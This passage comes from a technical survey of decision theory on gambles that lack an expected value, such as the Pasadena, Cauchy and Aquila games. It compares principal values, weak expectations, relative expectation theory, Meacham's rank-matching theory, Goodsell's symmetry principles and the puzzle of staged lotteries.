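For Pasadena, the wider window adds only gains between *n* and 2*n*. Each is at most 2*n*, and their combined probability is at most P(|*X*| > *n*), so they raise the truncated expectation by at most

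2*n* · P(|*X*| > *n*) → 0.

Pasadena has thin tails, so the limit is zero and the value stays at ln 2. When *n* is one million, for instance, the wider window adds only one payoff, a gain of about 1.34 million on toss 25. This raises the truncated expectation by 1/25, from 0.673 to 0.713, and later additions are smaller.

| Game | Cut-offs −*n* and *n* | Cut-offs −*n* and 2*n* |
|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | ln 2 | ln 2 |
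| Alternating game | ln 2 | 1.5 ln 2 |
| Cauchy | 0 | (ln 2)/π |
| Aquila | 0 | infinite |

The alternating game's tails are too heavy for the extra gains to become negligible.

Some unequal windows still change the Pasadena game's limit, despite its thin tails. If we count losses down to −*n* and gains up to *n*², we include about two gains for each loss. The limit is then 1.5 ln 2, the same as when we add the terms by repeatedly taking two gains and then one loss.

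Repeated play gives a reason to reject this window. In *N* plays of Pasadena, a payoff larger than *N* in size will very probably not occur, so a calculation that includes gains up to *N*² counts winnings that the agent almost certainly won't receive. In *N* plays of the Cauchy game, there is about a 47% chance of at least one payoff larger than *N* in size, so this reasoning doesn't apply.

### How far symmetry goes

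Wilkinson appeals to symmetry to defend a related rule against the charge of arbitrariness. If a gamble is symmetric about *v*, a risk-neutral agent should be indifferent between the gamble and getting *v* for certain. The Cauchy game is symmetric about 0, so it should be worth 0, not 0.22.

Reversing the bet gives another argument for 0. If every gain in the Cauchy game becomes a loss of the same size, and every loss becomes a gain, the possible payoffs and their probabilities stay the same, so the reversed game should have the same value. But the two sides of a bet should have opposite values, so if one side is worth 0.22, the other should be worth −0.22. The value can be both the same and opposite only if it is 0.

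Vallentyne and Lauwers would dispute the first step of this argument. They hold that the symmetric St. Petersburg game and its reversal are incomparable, not equally valuable. They trust the principle behind the step only for gambles with a finite weak expectation, and the Cauchy game does not have one. Symmetry may therefore show only that *if* the Cauchy game has a value, the value is 0.

Symmetry can also fix the value of some games that aren't symmetric. The alternating game has gains of 2, 4, 6 and so on, and losses of 3, 5, 7 and so on. Suppose that changing some payoffs changes a game's value by the expected value of the changes, whenever that is finite. Then one can turn the alternating game into a symmetric one and keep track of the difference:

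1. Use an extra random draw to split each gain of 2*k* into two parts, one of which has the same probability as the loss of 2*k* + 1.
2. Raise the gain on that part to 2*k* + 1, so that it mirrors the loss. Over all *k*, these raises have an expected value of 1/(2·3) + 1/(4·5) + … = 1 − ln 2.
3. Replace the gain on the other part with 0. Over all *k*, this removes an expected value of 2/(1·3) + 2/(3·5) + … = 1.

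The resulting game is symmetric about 0, so it is worth 0. The changes lowered the value by 1 − (1 − ln 2) = ln 2, so the alternating game was worth ln 2. This agrees with its principal value and conflicts with the 1.5 ln 2 that the unequal cut-off gives.

No such conversion works for the Pasadena game. Its large gains and losses alternate at sizes too far apart, so the changes needed to reach any symmetric game have no finite expected value. Pasadena's value therefore has to rest on the argument from repeated play. Neither argument alone applies to a lottery that gives an even chance of Pasadena and the Cauchy game, because its tails are too heavy for a weak expectation and it inherits Pasadena's uneven payoffs. The 2014 rule values this lottery at half of ln 2, about 0.35, but justifying that figure requires both arguments and the assumption that a lottery's value is the average of the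 values of its prizes.

In other cases, symmetry supports values that the 2014 rule doesn't give. Adding 1 to every payoff of the symmetric St. Petersburg game gives a game that is symmetric about 1 but has no principal value. Wilkinson's rule values this game at 1. It ignores the same small probability at each end of the distribution and takes the limit as that probability shrinks to zero. Wilkinson argues that no other way of taking the limit consistently values symmetric gambles at their centres. If that is right, symmetry is a reason to cut off equal probabilities at the two ends, which isn't always the same as cutting off payoffs at −*n* and *n*.

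## Comparing gambles by their differences, and what stays unvalued

An agent choosing between two gambles needs to know which is better, but not necessarily what either is worth. The principal-value rule values each gamble separately and then compares the values. An older rival rule compares the gambles directly, using the differences between their payoffs, and can rank some gambles that have no value of their own.

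### Relative expectations

Colyvan (2008), in *Relative Expectation Theory*, proposed ranking two gambles by their relative expectation. The method subtracts one gamble's payoff from the other's in each state, multiplies each difference by the probability of that state, and adds the results. If the order of adding makes no difference, the total is the amount by which one gamble is better than the other.

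Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena in every state, so its relative expectation over Pasadena is 1. Subtracting the payoffs state by state before summing cancels the terms that leave each game without an expected value, so the calculation needs neither a cut-off nor repeated plays. When both gambles have finite expected values, the relative expectation is the difference between those values.

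The theory also ranks gambles when neither is better in every state. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a game that pays 0.2 units less than St. Petersburg if the first toss is heads and one unit more otherwise. Both games have infinite expected values, but the relative expectation of the new game over St. Petersburg is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4. That seems right, since the agent accepts an even chance of losing 0.2 in return for an even chance of gaining 1.

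Meacham points out that the theory can't compare Pasadena with doing nothing, because the difference between them is just Pasadena. It also can't compare Altadena with Pasadena when each game uses its own coin. The payoffs are then independent, and the difference between them has infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses. Yet using a second coin doesn't seem to make Altadena any less attractive.

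The third limit affects even ordinary bets. Suppose a friend will toss a fair coin if the agent makes a small bet, but a coin biased in the agent's favour if the agent makes a large one. The standard rule handles this easily, but relative expectation theory doesn't apply, because the choice changes the probabilities of the states.

Bartha developed another comparative theory, based on "relative utilities", partly because Pasadena's lack of an expected value seemed to make decision theory useless even where the right choice is obvious. For example, suppose an agent must choose between pizza and Chinese food, and each meal comes with some chance of a Pasadena game. Neither option has an expected value, however much the agent prefers pizza. Vallentyne and Lauwers reply that the problem disappears once Pasadena has a weak expectation, because the chance of playing it then has a finite value.

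In *Making Ado Without Expectations* (2016), Colyvan and Hájek conclude that both comparative theories help but neither solves all the problems. Meacham adds that Bartha's theory yields no recommendations without further assumptions about the agent's preferences.

Colyvan and Hájek also suggested matching states that have equal probabilities, which would restore Altadena's advantage of 1 when the games use different coins. Meacham objects that a very slight bias in one coin would break the match, even though it shouldn't matter. The objection is convincing for a bias towards heads. But any bias towards tails, however small, matters a great deal, because it makes Pasadena's probability-weighted payoffs eventually grow instead of shrink.

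### Adding long-run averages

Vallentyne and Lauwers combine Colyvan's theory with Easwaran's 2008 rule. They take the state-by-state difference between two gambles and value it by its weak expectation. By this method, a game that pays the St. Petersburg amount plus the Pasadena amount on the same coin tosses is better than St. Petersburg by ln 2. Colyvan's theory gives no answer here, and Easwaran's rule gives neither game a finite value.

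The combination also removes two limits of relative expectations. First, the difference between Pasadena and nothing has a weak expectation of ln 2. Second, when the games use separate coins, Altadena's average approaches 1 + ln 2 and Pasadena's approaches ln 2, so the average difference still approaches 1.

Some games have long-run averages that stay within a range but don't approach a single number. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a game like Meacham's Varying Pasadena, except that its truncated expectation keeps moving between 0 and 1. After a large number of plays, the average is almost certainly within a small margin of that range, but where it falls depends on the number of plays. They give this game the interval value [0, 1].

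Intervals can rank games and bound the difference in their values. A game valued at [4, 5] is between 1 and 3 units better than a game valued at [2, 3]. Varying Pasadena is valued at [1, 2] and is therefore better than nothing.

When the average difference has no such limits, Vallentyne and Lauwers tentatively call the gambles incomparable. This includes even two St. Petersburg-like games with identical payoffs and probabilities, if an extra coin toss decides which one pays and which pays nothing. The difference is then a large gain or an equally large loss, and its average does not converge.

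### Matching outcomes by rank

Meacham's Difference Minimizing Theory also subtracts payoffs, but it matches them by rank instead of by state. It orders each gamble's outcomes from worst to best and compares outcomes at the same point in the two distributions, such as the median with the median and the worst 1% with the worst 1%. It then takes the stable principal value of the differences. If the truncated differences never converge but eventually stay positive, and their tails are stable, the theory still ranks the first gamble higher.

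Under this theory, the Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game by 1, whichever coins the games use, because each Altadena outcome is one unit higher than the Pasadena outcome of the same rank. The Pasadena game is better than nothing by ln 2, its stable principal value. The theory also applies when the agent's choice affects the probabilities.

The theory always treats gambles with the same payoffs and probabilities as equal, as Stochastic Equivalence requires, but this has odd consequences. Suppose an agent plays St. Petersburg and then bets the winnings, double or nothing, on a fair coin. The combined gamble has the same payoffs and probabilities as St. Petersburg, except that it gives an even chance of nothing instead of an even chance of 2 units. The theory therefore ranks it one unit below St. Petersburg, although the extra bet would be fair for any amount the agent had won.

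A theorem that Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 2009, which Meacham discusses, provides a related example. Here the extra bet instead doubles the winnings on heads and replaces them with 2 units on tails. The resulting game has the same payoffs and probabilities as St. Petersburg, and so does the version with heads and tails reversed. But the average of the two versions pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game in every state.

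Meacham accepts that the average of two gambles can be better than either. Vallentyne and Lauwers instead deny that gambles with the same payoffs and probabilities must be equally good. Each position gives up a principle that holds for ordinary gambles. Wilkinson notes that Meacham's theory also violates Independence, the axiom that mixing each of two gambles with a third, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

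### When values don't add up

One drawback of principal values, which weak expectations avoid, is that the value of two gambles together can differ from the sum of their values. For example, let *U* be a random number that exceeds each number *u* ≥ 1 with probability 1/*u*. One of three equally likely states occurs, independently of *U*, and the gambles *X* and *Y* pay as follows.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Stable principal value |
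|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | *U* | −*U* | 0 | 0 |
| *Y* | *U* | 0 | −*U* | 0 |
| *X* + *Y* | 2*U* | −*U* | −*U* | −(2/3) ln 2 ≈ −0.46 |

*X* and *Y* are each symmetric about 0. When the agent holds both, however, the gain is twice as large in state 1 and therefore reaches the cut-off sooner. The expected value of *U*, counting only values up to *n*, is ln *n*. The gain of 2*U* counts only when *U* is at most *n*/2, so the truncated expectation of *X* + *Y* is

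(1/3) · [2 ln(*n*/2) − 2 ln *n*] = −(2/3) ln 2.

If someone offers the agent 0.1 units to take *X* and another 0.1 to take *Y*, each offer looks worth accepting by itself, but the two offers together are worth about −0.26.

Weak expectations can't fail this way. The average payoff from two games together is the sum of their separate averages. If each average has a 99% chance of being within 0.01 of its weak expectation, there is at least a 98% chance that both are, and then their sum is within 0.02 of the sum of the weak expectations. This holds even when the two games depend on the same coin.

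The example also shows why one can't simply apply principal values to Colyvan's state-by-state differences. Consider three gambles that pay (*U*, −*U*, 0), (−*U*, 0, *U*) and (0, *U*, −*U*) in the three states. Subtracting the second from the first gives (2*U*, −*U*, −*U*), so the first is worse by 0.46. By the same calculation, the second is worse than the third, and the third is worse than the first. An agent who followed this rule would always prefer to swap the gamble they held for another of the three.

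Meacham's theory avoids the cycle because the three gambles have identical distributions and therefore count as equal. Vallentyne and Lauwers avoid it by calling the gambles incomparable, since the differences between them have no weak expectation. Neither approach makes principal values additive.

### Shifting, rescaling and reversing

Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, instead derives values from principles about how gambles are ranked. Goodsell proposes that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when every payoff in both gambles rises by the same amount, or when every payoff doubles. Goodsell also proposes that the ranking reverses when every gain becomes an equal loss and every loss an equal gain.

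Goodsell's principles are substantive additions to decision theory. They do not follow from the fact that utility has no natural zero or unit, because changing the zero or unit only gives the same outcomes new numbers, while the principles replace outcomes with better or worse ones. Goodsell proves that the principles are consistent with a standard set of axioms.

The principles can assign values to some unstable games, such as the alternating St. Petersburg game. It pays (−2)^*n* when the first heads comes on toss *n*, so the payoffs are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. Its truncated expectations alternate between −1 and 0, so it has no principal value. But half the time the game pays −2, and half the time it pays −2 times the result of a fresh game, so it contains a copy of itself with the payoffs doubled and their signs reversed.

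Suppose the game were better than a certain −1/2. Doubling its payoffs and reversing their signs would then give a game worse than a certain 1. The original game is an even chance of −2 or this new game, so it would be worse than the average of −2 and 1, which is −1/2. This contradicts the assumption. The same argument shows that the game can't be worse than −1/2, so it must be worth −1/2.

Goodsell also derives the value ln 2 for Pasadena. Mirror symmetry can't fix this value by itself, but adding rescaling gives an argument that doesn't depend on repeated play:

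1. Increase Pasadena's losses from 2, 4, 64/6 and so on to 4, 16/3, 64/5 and so on, keeping their probabilities. The expected cost of these changes is (1 − 1/2) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = ln 2.
2. Each loss is now twice the size of the matching gain and half as likely.
3. Making all the gains four times as large and a quarter as likely, with a payoff of 0 otherwise, rearranges them with no net change in expected value. Making them twice as large and half as likely must therefore also leave their value unchanged, because doing so twice has the same effect as the larger change.
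4. The gains and losses in the altered game therefore balance, and it is worth 0. Pasadena was better by ln 2.

This argument needs a continuity axiom, which says roughly that if a series of gambles share a ranking, and their expected difference from another gamble shrinks to zero, then that gamble has the same ranking. With this axiom, Goodsell's principles also imply relative expectation theory. They give the value ln 2 to Bartha's Arroyo game, which pays 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on. The Arroyo game is identical to the alternating game, which has a stable principal value of ln 2. The alternating St. Petersburg game is a different game, despite its similar name. Goodsell leaves open whether the principles imply Easwaran's two rules in general.

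Both derivations also assume that any two gambles are comparable. Without that assumption, the alternating St. Petersburg game could be neither better nor worse than −1/2, nor equal to it. Vallentyne and Lauwers reject the assumption, and Meacham's theory leaves some pairs of gambles unranked, such as the symmetric St. Petersburg game and getting nothing. Goodsell's theory, like the principal-value rule, isn't additive. Both give *X* and *Y* each the value 0 and their sum the value −(2/3) ln 2, so the failure doesn't come only from Easwaran's choice of cut-off.

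### Infinite values and the far future

Extending the principal-value rule to infinite values leaves many infinitely valuable gambles unranked against each other. For example, the St. Petersburg gamble and a version that pays one unit more in every state both have infinite value. Colyvan's theory, which compares gambles by their differences, ranks the improved version higher by 1, so it can rank some gambles that can't be ranked by valuing each one separately.

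Wilkinson argues that such gaps may matter outside thought experiments. In his model, future civilisation spreads into isolated clusters, which can die out or found new ones, and the average life may be good or bad. The resulting distribution of total value resembles the Aquila game. If we give this model any positive probability, every available action lacks an expected value, even when the choice is between two breakfast cereals.

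Weak expectations don't help, because the average of repeated Aquila games never settles near one value. A version of Colyvan's theory that matches outcomes by rank can compare choices between two cereals that lead to the same distribution of outcomes, and it ranks saving a life now above doing nothing. But it can't rank actions that change the chance of human extinction, because they change the probability of playing the Aquila game at all, so the game's infinite expected gains and losses no longer cancel.

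Easwaran's principal-value rule can compare the options when the game is symmetric, but not when good futures are more likely than bad ones, contrary to Wilkinson's claim that it can do so in all the cases considered. When good futures are more likely, the game's truncated expectation grows roughly with the square root of the cut-off, so its principal value is infinite. A political reform that makes good futures still more likely leaves that value infinite, so the rule can't rank the reform higher.

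Meacham's theory and Wilkinson's extended rule do rank the reform higher, because they compare the two distributions before taking a limit. Both also imply that even a tiny increase in the probability of a positively skewed future outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson suspects that no faithful extension of expected value theory can avoid this implication.

### Lotteries in stages

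Compound lotteries raise a problem even for the Pasadena game. Goodsell reports that Lauwers and Vallentyne argue in *A Tree Can Make a Difference* (2017) that two actions can differ in choiceworthiness even if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

The Pasadena game illustrates how the stages could matter. Suppose the agent first learns which of the following groups contains the toss that gave the first heads, and only later learns the exact toss. Each group contains two tosses that would bring a gain and one that would bring a loss.

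| Possible tosses | Probability of the group | Expected payoff, given the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 2 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| 5, 7 or 4 | 0.102 | 0.91 |
| 9, 11 or 6 | 0.018 | 1.96 |
| 13, 15 or 8 | 0.004 | 4.58 |

The expected payoff keeps rising in later groups. Multiplying each group's expected payoff by its probability and adding the results gives 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04. The order of addition doesn't matter, because all the terms are positive. Yet the payoffs and their overall probabilities are the same as in the one-stage game, which is worth about 0.69. For a gamble with a finite expected value, the two calculations would always agree.

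An agent who values the Pasadena game at 0.69 would sell it for 0.75. But after learning the group, whichever it is, the agent would value the game at 0.91 or more and would pay 0.90 to buy it back, losing 0.15 for certain. Easwaran's two rules, Meacham's theory and Goodsell's all give Pasadena the value ln 2, about 0.69, whether or not it has stages, so an agent who follows any of them can avoid this loss only by anticipating the second trade.
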